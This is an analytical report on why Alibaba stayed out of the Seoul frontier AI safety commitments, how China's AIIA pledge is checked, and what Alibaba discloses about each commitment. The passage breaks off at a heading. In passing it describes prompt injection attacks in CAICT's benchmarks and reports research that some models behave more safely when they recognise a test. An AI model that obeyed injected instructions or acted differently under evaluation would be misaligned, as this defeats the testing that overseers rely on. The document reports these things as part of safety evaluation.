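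## Did the Seoul commitments give companies enough reason to join?

The Seoul commitments gave a large company little reason to join. They had no legal force, nobody was assigned to judge whether a company kept them, and signing did not give access to any market. The main reward was publicity, which Alibaba needed less than Zhipu did. But the commitments' weakness also made them easy to sign, so it can't explain on its own why Alibaba stayed out.

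### What was at stake in signing?

The UK government's text does not name a body that could investigate a signatory, rule that it had broken a promise or remove it from the list. It also does not offer signatories anything in return, such as easier access to the British market or lighter regulation.

A company deciding whether to sign could also consider how an earlier voluntary promise had turned out. Around the Bletchley summit, four major developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. Less than a month later, the UK government announced a new set of voluntary promises. When Computer Weekly asked the UK technology department when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak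 for themselves" and gave no date.

So a signatory mainly risked its reputation, and only if outsiders kept track. A few did, including the testing organisation METR, whose public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows which signatories have published a safety framework and which have not. A company that signs and does nothing is therefore slightly worse off than one that never signs. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are listed as having published no framework. Alibaba hasn't published one either, but it isn't listed because it didn't sign the Seoul commitments.

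Other researchers record Alibaba's absence, but not prominently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) mentions in a footnote that Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's index marks Alibaba as "Not Signed" under one of its 37 indicators.

The domestic pledge has no legal force either. The difference is in who was asking.

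| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance that MIIT guides |
| Who notices a refusal | Foreign officials, a few researchers and journalists | CAICT, probably MIIT, and the competitors that signed |
| What refusal might cost | Some good publicity, and perhaps a say in later standards | Goodwill with people who evaluate Alibaba's models and advise its regulators |
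| What a breach might cost | Criticism from researchers and the press | No known penalty, but possibly closer attention from CAICT or officials |

The two rows on cost are inferences, and the domestic one is easy to exaggerate. Moonshot was not among the first signatories of the AIIA commitments, yet it has since released models that compete with Alibaba's best. But Alibaba deals with Chinese officials over many more businesses than Moonshot does, so it had more to gain from keeping officials happy.

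### How many signatories published a framework?

Just over half of the companies published a safety framework by the Paris deadline. The nearest thing to a count at that date is an early copy of METR's list, which indexes the frameworks but does not grade them. The copy is undated but must come from after 7 February 2025, because it includes the companies that joined that day, and from before August, when xAI replaced the draft on the list.

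METR counted 11 published frameworks from 20 signatories, including xAI's draft, so the number on the day of the deadline was probably 11 or slightly lower. Ten of the 16 companies that signed in May 2024 had published one. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

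The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test nine days after the Paris summit opened. It checked the original 16 signatories against each part of the promise and found that most had failed to meet at least one part, including Meta and xAI, although both had published a document.

Nvidia later brought the total to 12. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, which matches if IBM and Samsung are included.

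The total does not seem to have changed since. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, still counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2026. Mistral and Zhipu still had none in June 2026. But the Future of Life Institute's index covers only seven of the 20 signatories, so one of the smaller companies could have published a framework by now.

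Twelve out of 20 is a poor result for a promise that mainly required a company to write a document. But the commitments probably had some effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. That is what we would expect if a February deadline had hurried some companies.

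Developers could also publish a framework without signing. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments, but Elmgren and colleagues report that it published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models.

### How much did the published frameworks promise?

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept. At least one researcher scored each framework, and others checked the scores for consistency.

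Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best part of every framework would have scored 54 per cent.

The scores look terrible partly because the standard is so high. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to learn from accidents, and SaferAI chose a benchmark that it calls aspirational. It also scored only what the documents promised, so a careful company with a vague framework would do badly. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

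The wording of the frameworks matters more to the question of incentives than their scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualified important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" rather than measurable conditions. Alibaba could have met the Paris deadline with a similarly worded framework. Its lawyers might still have objected, but by February 2025 they would have had many examples to copy.

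Sixteen companies made another voluntary pledge, to the White House, between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well each company had kept it. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than every non-member, with the six members averaging 74.4 per cent and the other ten companies 40.7 per cent.

The forum publishes technical reports that help companies keep such promises, and its members can see what the others are doing. But its members were among the largest and most closely watched developers, so they might have scored well without it. Still, a promise with no penalties seems to work better when a company's peers care whether the company keeps it. Alibaba is not a member of the forum, and most of its Chinese competitors had not signed the Seoul commitments, so it would have faced little pressure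 from peers.

### Signatories that weakened their promises

xAI weakened its promise before it had finished writing it. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for what its models could do, and its final version of August 2025 left them out. In July, between the two, it released Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues say exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

Anthropic's change matters more, because Anthropic invented this kind of framework. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The stop clause in the Seoul commitments closely resembles this commitment and may have been modelled on it. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

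Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations, and explains this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops development while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research.

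Williams and Freund disliked this change at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. But they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. The old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without them. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have been expensive.

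Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. I find the argument about honesty fairly persuasive as a defence of Anthropic, but it undermines the Seoul commitments. If the company that pioneered the pause can't promise to pause alone, individual promises by 20 companies to do so were never worth very much.

It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. They allow a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, which Anthropic did. But the clause on when a company must stop developing or deploying a model has no exception for what competitors are doing. No body exists to settle the question, so it could remain unresolved indefinitely.

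The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In July 2026 it still wanted Anthropic to reverse its change. The companies' changes came too late to explain Alibaba's choice in May 2024 or February 2025, but they make signing now less attractive, because Alibaba would be accepting a stop clause that the best-known signatories have backed away from.

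### What has changed since 2024?

Later summits put less weight on safety. Britain's 2023 summit was called the AI Safety Summit, France's in 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India's in 2026 the AI Impact Summit. The names alone are weak evidence, but the New Delhi pledge for companies also left out severe risk.

At Seoul, ministers also agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, with proposals to discuss before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have made the companies' commitments easier to check and harder to satisfy with a lax limit. Stelling and colleagues still found companies using their own vague thresholds, so if governments did agree on shared ones, companies had not adopted them.

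Law has become more important as the summits have focused less on safety. The EU's AI Act is the law most likely to apply to Alibaba, because it covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August 2026. Developers of models that pose systemic risks, the Act's term for the most serious dangers, have extra duties. Those that sign the EU's code of practice must give its AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

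According to the Future of Life Institute, the code also requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Alibaba has not signed the code, but that doesn't exempt it from the Act. If one of its models fell under the stricter rules, Alibaba would have to show compliance another way or keep the model out of Europe, which is difficult once the weights are public.

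American state laws are less likely to matter to Alibaba. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for such reports, and Illinois has also passed legislation. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

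Alibaba already lists prices for Qwen4-Max in Virginia, so American rules may apply to it. But a state would first have to establish that its law covered Alibaba, and then enforce it against a company whose managers are mostly in China. Even if the state succeeded, a $1 million penalty would be trivial for a group of Alibaba's size, and losing American customers would hurt it more.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't bind Alibaba, since only US companies signed it. American customers might come to expect similar promises from foreign suppliers, but it is too early to tell.

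A joint agreement to slow down would be a bigger change. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify.

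Alibaba would be an obvious company to include in such a deal. The deal would also give Alibaba some assurance that its competitors would stop too, which the Seoul commitments never offered. So far the deal is only an idea, and the companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

### Do voluntary pledges turn into law?

A pledge with no penalties can still matter if lawmakers later adopt its terms. Williams and Freund say that company safety frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. On this view, a company that dismissed the Seoul commitments as empty in 2024 would have misjudged them, because later laws would impose the same duties and fine companies that broke them.

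California's SB 53 fits this account quite well. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework and follow it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and the state can fine them for violating it. This was presumably easier for lawmakers to require because a dozen companies had already written such a document.

The Seoul commitments' share of the credit is harder to judge. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the Seoul promise to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. California could have borrowed the idea directly from those companies, which are all based there or have a parent company that is. The commitments probably helped by spreading the practice to companies like Amazon and Microsoft, making it look like an industry norm.

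The law may also have changed what companies are willing to promise. If California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, they have a reason to make those frameworks vague. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause are among those five. The timing is consistent with fear of fines having influenced them, but there is no proof that it did, and Anthropic gave a different reason for its change.

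The reply is right that voluntary pledges can shape law, but this gave Alibaba little reason to sign, because these laws apply to companies whether or not they signed in Seoul. Signing early might have given Alibaba some practice at writing a framework and perhaps a little influence over foreign rules. It could expect more influence at home, where an earlier AIIA pledge had already contributed to regulations that Alibaba must obey.

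### Why did anyone sign?

Weak incentives better explain why so many signatories failed to keep their commitments than why Alibaba didn't sign. If breaking a promise carries almost no penalty, Alibaba or any other company could have signed, enjoyed the publicity and done nothing more. The Midas Project warned in February 2025 that companies might do this.

Many of the companies that signed had another reason to join, because governments they needed good relations with were asking them to. Nine of the original 16 had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For them, the Seoul commitments extended a promise to the most powerful government in their industry. Naver and Samsung come from South Korea, which was hosting the summit, and Mistral comes from France, which was hosting the next one.

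Alibaba had made no such promise to Washington, and its own government was not among those asking companies to sign. Seven months later, when a body close to its government asked, it signed China's commitments. This explains the difference between Alibaba and Google better than the weakness of the Seoul commitments, which was the same for both companies.

This explanation doesn't account for Zhipu, which signed even though the commitments were just as weak and China's government was no more involved than in Alibaba's case. Zhipu may have signed in the hope of publicity, but that doesn't explain why some young companies signed and others didn't. Personal conviction, a contact among the organisers or a chief executive who happened to say yes could each have made the difference, and a comparison of incentives wouldn't reveal any of these.

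## How is the domestic pledge checked?

CAICT checks the pledge mostly by asking signatories to describe their own safety work. It publishes summaries of these descriptions, but nobody is known to have checked whether the descriptions are true. Alibaba probably submitted one, though neither CAICT nor the company is known to have confirmed it. This is still more follow-up than the Seoul signatories face, because the text of their pledge doesn't assign anyone to ask them about their safety work.

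### From the first request to the public site

CAICT asked the signatories for details of their work by 15 March 2025, less than three months after the AIIA released the pledge. Around the World AI Conference that July, CAICT and the AIIA opened a public website for the commitments. Concordia AI reported that the site listed five new signatories alongside the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of general-purpose models, and the list still did not include Moonshot, the only large developer missing from the first one.

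In January 2026 CAICT again counted 22 signatories and said that 18 companies had disclosed what they were doing under the six commitments. It dated those disclosures to July 2025, so no more companies seem to have signed the pledge or reported on it in the following six months.

The AIIA rate of 18 out of 22 is higher than the Seoul rate of 12 out of 20, but the AIIA signatories had an easier task. They had to describe their practices to an organisation they already dealt with, while the Seoul signatories had to publish a document under their own names that critics could criticise in detail. METR also names the Seoul signatories that have published nothing, whereas CAICT's January report does not name the four missing from its count.

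### What is in the 43 published items?

CAICT boiled the companies' reports down to 43 items, which it calls typical practices. According to CAICT, they include:

- how companies organise their safety teams;
- their plans for managing risk;
- their safety baselines;
- their methods of red-teaming;
- their arrangements for responding to emergencies.

CAICT says the companies also reported on data security, transparency and frontier safety research, the other subjects of the pledge.

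CAICT appears to have merged or selected the companies' answers, since the total would have been 108 if each of the 18 companies had described just one practice under each of the six commitments.

Concordia AI calls the 43 items "common practices" and found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what any individual company does. Neither Concordia AI nor CAICT attributes any of them to a named company. Concordia AI wrote soon after the site opened, so CAICT could have added detail later, but in January 2026 it still counted 43 items.

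The items on safety baselines should be the most useful, since baselines are the pledge's closest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds. But to judge a baseline, an outsider needs to know where a particular company has set it and what happens when a model falls short, and a summary of typical practice can't provide that. If one company refuses to release a model that helps with cyberattacks and another only checks that its chatbot avoids banned topics, both could truthfully report that they have a baseline.

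A statement that a company has a safety team would also not reveal whether that team can delay a product. CAICT itself warns that in large companies AI safety usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and IT staff elsewhere in the group. It doesn't say this about Alibaba, though Alibaba is a large group.

Elsewhere in its January report, CAICT describes specific security measures at two companies that signed the pledge. It says iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and runs simulated break-ins to look for faults such as unauthorized access, and that a Tencent tool checks 30 kinds of AI component for known flaws. It is unclear whether these examples came from the companies' disclosures, but they show that a company can describe its security concretely without revealing much that would help attackers.

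### Is Alibaba among the 18?

Alibaba, one of the original 17 signatories, probably reported. If all 18 companies that reported were signatories, at least 13 of them were from the original group, because only five joined later. At most four of the original signatories could therefore have failed to report.

Alibaba also works with CAICT. In the January report, CAICT thanks Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd., the legal entity that signed the pledge, for its support. It also says that Tencent, Alibaba and other companies have set up organisations to govern AI safety. CAICT may have learned this from the disclosures, but it could just as easily have learned it from Alibaba's public documents or from conversations during the drafting.

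None of this confirms that Alibaba reported, because CAICT also thanks a bank and a coal research institute, neither of which was among the first signatories. Even if Alibaba did report, outsiders could not tell from the published items which practices were its own, so they have to turn to the company's own publications for details.

### Who could check the claims?

CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with signatory companies through disclosure and "testing and verification" (测试验证). In its January 2026 report, CAICT still describes testing as something the industry could do in future, through self-discipline pledges, sandboxes (isolated test environments) and three-way cooperation. The tests would be partly to make sure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. CAICT gives no date and does not say who would do the testing or whether a company that failed would face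 consequences.

CAICT already has the means to test models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark through the AIIA with more than 30 other organisations. According to CAICT, the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model is working on, hoping that the model will obey them. The tests cover over 30 kinds of safety problem in three areas: "bottom lines and red lines", data security and social ethics.

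CAICT describes the benchmark as a way to stay within the limits of compliance, so its "red lines" differ from Seoul's thresholds, which concern severe risks such as a model helping somebody build a weapon. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark around content, protection, applications, scenarios and the frontier. The frontier category may bring the benchmark closer to severe risks, depending on what CAICT tests under it.

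CAICT also has a detailed test for models that write code. It combined fragments of real open-source projects with malicious requests to make more than 15,000 test items, which cover nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. So CAICT has the technical ability to check signatories' models, but something else prevents it from doing so.

The January report gives no benchmark scores for individual companies, but it does give some overall results from a different kind of test. CAICT found that language models produced false or unfounded output more than 10 per cent of the time, and that models which also handle images or other media did so more than 30 per cent of the time. These figures don't show whether Qwen did better or worse than its competitors.

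Publishing scores would help, but a benchmark could check only part of the pledge. If a company claimed that specialists had red-teamed its model thoroughly and simple attacks then worked on the model, the claim would look doubtful. A good score would prove less, because the company might have trained the model on similar questions. CAICT also cites research suggesting that some models behave more safely when they recognise a test. And no test of a model's answers can show whether the company encrypts customer data, has a plan for emergencies or gives its safety lead any authority. To check those things, somebody would have to inspect documents and systems and talk to staff.

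CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, with requirements for how companies organise themselves and control risks. An auditor could use a similar standard to check promises that a benchmark can't test. CAICT also points to a pilot in Singapore, where organisations from several countries had their AI systems tested and audited under a common framework. The pilot published reports on shared problems and good practice, so a similar scheme might not give the public each company's results.

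CAICT would be a slightly awkward judge because it drafted the pledge, collects the disclosures, and has an interest in the project looking successful. After the July 2025 launch, CAICT announced that foreign experts at the conference had highly praised the companies' voluntary commitments and what they had achieved. This praise is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's description of the published evidence. However, Chinese companies would probably show CAICT internal documents that they would never show a foreign researcher.

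Chinese regulators check some of what the pledge covers. CAICT notes that companies offering generative AI services should complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities before launch. This is a stronger check than anything in the pledge because it is part of the regulatory system and happens before launch. But a company that passes has met the regulator's requirements, which are not the same as its promises to the AIIA.

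Foreign researchers have to rely mainly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's survey fills some of the gaps, but only five of the nine companies completed it in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond.

Alibaba did not break the AIIA commitments by ignoring the survey, since signatories promise to be open about their safety measures but not to answer every questionnaire. xAI and Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments, also ignored it. But responding would have attached Alibaba's name to specific answers, which the pooled disclosures don't do.

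### Did companies sign the 2025 framework?

Companies probably did not sign a separate document in July 2025, although the evidence is incomplete. Elmgren and colleagues imply that there was a second round of signatures that month. If so, Alibaba would have had to decide whether to join, but they do not list the companies that took part, so their article doesn't show what Alibaba did.

Elmgren and colleagues' article names DeepSeek as missing, but Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original group, which suggests that DeepSeek remained a signatory of the original pledge. Elmgren and colleagues may have treated the newcomers as a second round, but in that case Alibaba and everyone else who had already signed were missing too. Or they may have had information about the launch that they did not publish.

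The launch seems to have been an event for institutions. CAICT says it released the framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute, among others. CAICT's announcement includes the full text in Chinese and English but no list of companies.

A paragraph that CAICT wrote in January 2026 is better evidence. It gives the number of signatories for the original pledge and for the Seoul commitments, but not for the 2025 framework. If companies had signed the framework separately, CAICT would have had good reason to include that number too. The July disclosures also covered six commitments, while the framework has seven, so the companies were evidently reporting on the original pledge.

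The commenter who disputed the article also claimed that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed their practices that July, but gave no support, so the claim is weak evidence. The commenter also called the framework a work plan, which is not quite right, because it is written as a set of promises and is labelled a code of conduct in its own text. But the commenter seems to have been right that there was no separate round of signatures.

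It is less clear whether the framework's additions apply to companies that had already signed. CAICT's promise to implement the framework with "signatory companies" suggests that it may regard the new text as an update for all of them. Alibaba might disagree, since it never publicly accepted the additions. A second round of disclosure could settle this in practice. If CAICT asked companies about international cooperation and misuse in high-risk scenarios, and Alibaba answered, Alibaba would find it hard to argue later that only the original text applied.

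### New pledges in 2026

CAICT is not known to have published new disclosures or added signatories since January 2026. Chinese companies have instead signed new pledges on narrower subjects.

In July 2026, 31 companies were the first to sign a convention on how AI agents handle personal information. Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) names Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and LinkSure among them. Alibaba may be one of the other 27.

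Alibaba did help to launch the broader convention on AI agents in November, along with CAICT, its affiliate Ant and others. Besides the automatic cut-off for agents that misbehave, Lianhe Zaobao reports provisions on users' final control over important decisions, on manipulation, and on protecting children and old people. The convention also calls for companies to monitor their agents, but Lianhe Zaobao mentions no arrangement for anyone to monitor the companies.

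Alibaba has now made a second set of promises through CAICT, although no one is known to have verified the first. There is a reasonable case for new pledges, because agents can now do things that few people worried about in December 2024, and the 2025 framework had dropped the original pledge's reference to agents.

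## What has Alibaba disclosed about each of the six commitments?

Alibaba has published something relevant to all six AIIA commitments. It gives the most detail on infrastructure security and safety research, and outsiders can download and try some of the research tools. It gives much less detail on its safety baseline and safety test results, which would best show whether a Qwen model was safe to release.

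Most of the evidence comes from Alibaba's *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告*, its environmental, social and governance (ESG) report for the year to 31 March 2026. The report has four pages on what the company calls technology ethics, up from two the previous year.

In those four pages, Alibaba names the UN's Global Digital Compact and China's Global AI Governance Initiative among the frameworks it draws on, but not the AIIA commitments. Alibaba evidently did not write the pages to show that it was keeping the pledge, so matching them to the six commitments takes some interpretation. Companies also write ESG reports largely for investors and leave out much that a safety researcher would want to know.

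### Commitment 1: Safety teams, baselines and open releases

Alibaba set up a technology ethics committee in September 2022, more than two years before the pledge. Alizila, Alibaba's news site, reported that the committee would include seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy, alongside company researchers, lawyers and compliance staff. Cheng Li, then chief technology officer, was to head it and said the committee aimed to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation".

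The committee proposed six principles, which Alibaba still uses. In their current form, they are people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. Nobody could test a model against these principles, so a company could release almost anything and claim to have followed them.

Alibaba says it has since supported the principles with a standing ethics organisation in each of its businesses and three sets of group rules, on ethics governance, ethics review and the security of AI technology. The ESG report gives the titles of these rules and outlines the review process, but it doesn't reproduce the rules.

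At Alibaba, data security and cybersecurity matters go directly to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee, while technology ethics goes to a management committee under the board's Sustainability Committee. AI ethics is therefore a step further from the board. According to Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future*, the management committee has three working groups, which cover technology ethics, supply chains, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Alibaba seems to treat AI ethics mainly as corporate responsibility, though a dangerous flaw in a model could still reach the Compliance and Risk Committee as a security matter.

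It is harder to say who leads Alibaba's work on AI safety. Wu Zeming has replaced Cheng as chief technology officer, and Alibaba does not appear to have said who now heads the ethics committee. A University of Hong Kong biography (2025) describes Fu Hongyu as the committee's head researcher. He also directs the AI Governance Center at Alibaba's research institute, where he is responsible for research on AI governance and data policy. The biography doesn't mention any authority over model releases.

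In April 2026 Alibaba created another body, an AI technology committee led by the chief executive, Eddie Wu, which probably matters more to Qwen. It oversees AI strategy and allocates computing power and staff across the group, according to Chen's *Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu to Head Firm’s New AI Steering Committee*. Wu Zeming convenes the committee, and Zhou Jingren is its chief AI architect. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reports that a third member, Li Feifei, became chief technology officer of the cloud business.

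None of these three roles is specifically for safety, though someone in one of them could be the leader the pledge calls for. Signatories must designate a leader but don't have to name that person publicly, so Alibaba may have kept this promise without outsiders knowing.

Alibaba is not known to have published a safety baseline for its models. CAICT's account of Alibaba's compliance rules lists the subjects they cover, but not how unsafe a model would have to be for Alibaba to judge it unacceptable.

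The closest substitute is certification under GB/T 45654-2025, China's national standard for generative AI safety, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Alibaba's *Business integrity* reports that Qwen models were among the first to be certified at the "enhanced" level. This is better evidence than a general principle because the requirements exist outside the company.

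The ESG report doesn't name the certifier or the version of Qwen that passed. The version matters because Alibaba replaces its flagship model about every three months. Alibaba also says it helped write the standard. Companies commonly do this because they know the technology, but it makes the certificate a little less independent than it first appears.

Alibaba Cloud and the office app DingTalk also have certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. These show that an organisation has certain procedures, but provide little information about how any particular model behaves. It is unclear whether the Alibaba Cloud certificate covers the people who build Qwen, whose results the company now reports separately from its cloud business.

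Alibaba says in its ESG report that its ethics review covers the weights, datasets and code it releases openly, because open projects spread widely and are hard to trace after publication. The review identifies and assesses risks, and applies a procedure suited to the type of technology and the level of risk. This is the report's most direct match for the pledge's clause on "appropriate" measures for open source.

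Alibaba doesn't say what reviewers look for in a model's weights, or whether they have ever delayed or stopped a release. It says security experts can veto the design of its cloud products, but its technology ethics pages don't mention a veto over models. Reviewers may well have one, but if so it is odd that Alibaba publicises only the cloud veto.

Since December 2023, Chinese rules have required organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics review committee. In August 2025, MIIT and other departments published draft rules specifically on AI ethics. Alibaba deserves some credit for setting up its committee before the 2023 rules took effect, but having one now is weaker evidence of voluntary effort.

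### Commitment 2: Testing before release

Alibaba has said repeatedly that it tests its models, but has published much more about its methods than about its results.

Qian Lei, an Alibaba vice president, gave an early account of the company's safety practices at a seminar in December 2024. *Alibaba has provided a governance path for AI* (Liu, 2024) reported the remarks six days after the AIIA released its commitments. According to Qian, Alibaba comprehensively assessed a model's safety before it went live, to ensure that its output met the required pass rate for each kind of risk. After deployment, Alibaba added external guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, and inspected them daily to check that they were working.

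A pass rate implies that Alibaba had some minimum standard, which could be the safety baseline in the pledge. But Liu gives no figure for it and doesn't say what Alibaba did when a model fell short.

The ESG report describes how testing fits into the development of a model:

1. Staff choose training data from sources with clear ownership and lawful origins.
2. Automatic filters and human reviewers remove discriminatory statements and other unwanted material.
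3. Trained workers label the data, keeping labels about safety separate from labels about usefulness, and others cross-check their work.
4. Developers train the model to recognise risky instructions and respond safely.
5. Testers evaluate the model by type of risk and method of attack, and developers use what they find to improve it.

Alibaba says it keeps adding questions to the test bank as new threats appear. The process is sensible, but other large developers could describe theirs in almost the same way, and outsiders can't tell how thoroughly Alibaba carries out each step.

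Alibaba's test framework, S-Eval, is easier to examine. It sorts risks into a four-level hierarchy, from eight broad dimensions down to 102 specific types. The levels don't rank risks by severity. The evaluation platform OpenCompass recommends S-Eval as a test set, so other researchers can apply it to Qwen and competing models. They could check how a model performs, but not whether Alibaba ran the same test on Qwen before releasing it.

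The technology ethics pages of Alibaba's ESG report don't include S-Eval scores for Qwen, the number of models that failed an evaluation, the red-teamers' findings or the length of the tests. Developers usually put such details in technical reports or model cards, which accompany a particular model, so their absence from an ESG report doesn't show that Alibaba has no results or has never published any.

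Alibaba has also invited outsiders to attack its systems, which the pledge does not require. In the year to March 2026 it held its first global AI security challenge, in which more than 3,000 participants ran tens of thousands of tests on the safety of models, their behaviour in realistic applications and the strength of guardrail products. The ESG report doesn't disclose how many attacks worked.

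The technology ethics pages do not break down Alibaba's evaluations by the fields the pledge prioritizes, so they do not show how Qwen performed on medical questions, for example.

They also don't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But an omission from an ESG report proves little. Alibaba announced Qwen4-Max's protections against these kinds of misuse only five months after the report came out, and it may have been working on severe risks for some time before that. To judge whether the protections worked, an outsider would need to know how much the model helped with dangerous tasks before and after Alibaba added them.

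Chinese regulators already require some of this testing as part of the assessment and filing before launch, so testing an online Qwen chatbot in China is partly compliance. Reviewing weights that other people will run on their own computers probably goes beyond those requirements, because the filing rules mainly cover services.

### Commitment 3: Data security

Alibaba describes its protection of customer data in more detail than its testing of models. It says it encrypts stored data, restricts access, backs up business data at least every seven days and practises recovering it at least once a year. In the year to March 2026 it carried out 11 special audits of privacy compliance. It reports that it had no major data leak that year, though it doesn't define "major".

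These disclosures fit the pledge's promises on encryption and access control quite well. They are specific enough that an auditor could ask for the backup logs or the 11 audit reports, but the public can't. Alibaba's description also suggests that the company itself supervises most of the privacy audits.

There is less evidence on training data. Alibaba describes how it selects and cleans the data, but its sections on data security and technology ethics do not mention data poisoning, which the third commitment requires signatories to detect and address. Cleaning offers only limited protection, because a filter that looks for discriminatory language could easily miss text that an attacker had planted to look harmless. Alibaba has many security engineers and has probably considered the problem, and it may check for poisoning under another name, such as its broader effort to keep risky data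 out of training.

The law requires much of the rest. Alibaba says it follows China's Personal Information Protection Law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which both restrict how companies collect, use and transfer personal data. Asking users for consent and letting them delete their accounts are therefore poor evidence that Alibaba acted because of the AIIA pledge. Some internal measures, such as a system that uses AI to spot unusual data access and creates a repair order, seem to be Alibaba's own way of meeting its legal duties.

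### Commitment 4: Infrastructure security

Alibaba's disclosures match this commitment more closely than the other five, covering everything in it from monitoring to improvements after an incident. The company scans for vulnerabilities, pays outside researchers who find flaws, and has a team that runs simulated attacks on its AI infrastructure. After an incident, staff look for the underlying cause, assign responsibility and fix the problem.

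Some of the details are concrete. Alibaba held nine cybersecurity drills in the year to March 2026. It also went from simulating network failures to physically disconnecting whole buildings at two of its main data centres, in Zhangbei and Nantong, and says services recovered within minutes. Alibaba probably wouldn't have included such a risky exercise if it had made up its emergency plans for the report.

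Some evidence also comes from outside Alibaba. The market research firm IDC gave Alibaba Cloud the highest score in all seven parts of its 2025 assessment of Chinese public cloud providers' security capabilities. Cloud customers can also consult SOC reports, in which independent auditors examine a company's internal controls, so they can check much more than the public can.

All this shows that Alibaba takes care of the computers on which Qwen runs, but not how it would respond if a model did something dangerous while every server worked normally. Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance* describes group-wide rules for classifying and grading incidents, which presumably apply to AI, but no procedure specifically for a misbehaving model. Alibaba says on its technology ethics pages that it monitors models and applications in use, warns of anomalies and makes corrections, but it gives no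 examples.

Chinese cybersecurity law requires many of these basic protections, and separate rules govern the handling of software flaws. Alibaba says it reports major risks to regulators as the law requires, and it has presumably been careful to do so since the Log4j episode. Its test of disconnecting a working data centre looks more like a voluntary choice.

### Commitment 5: Transparency

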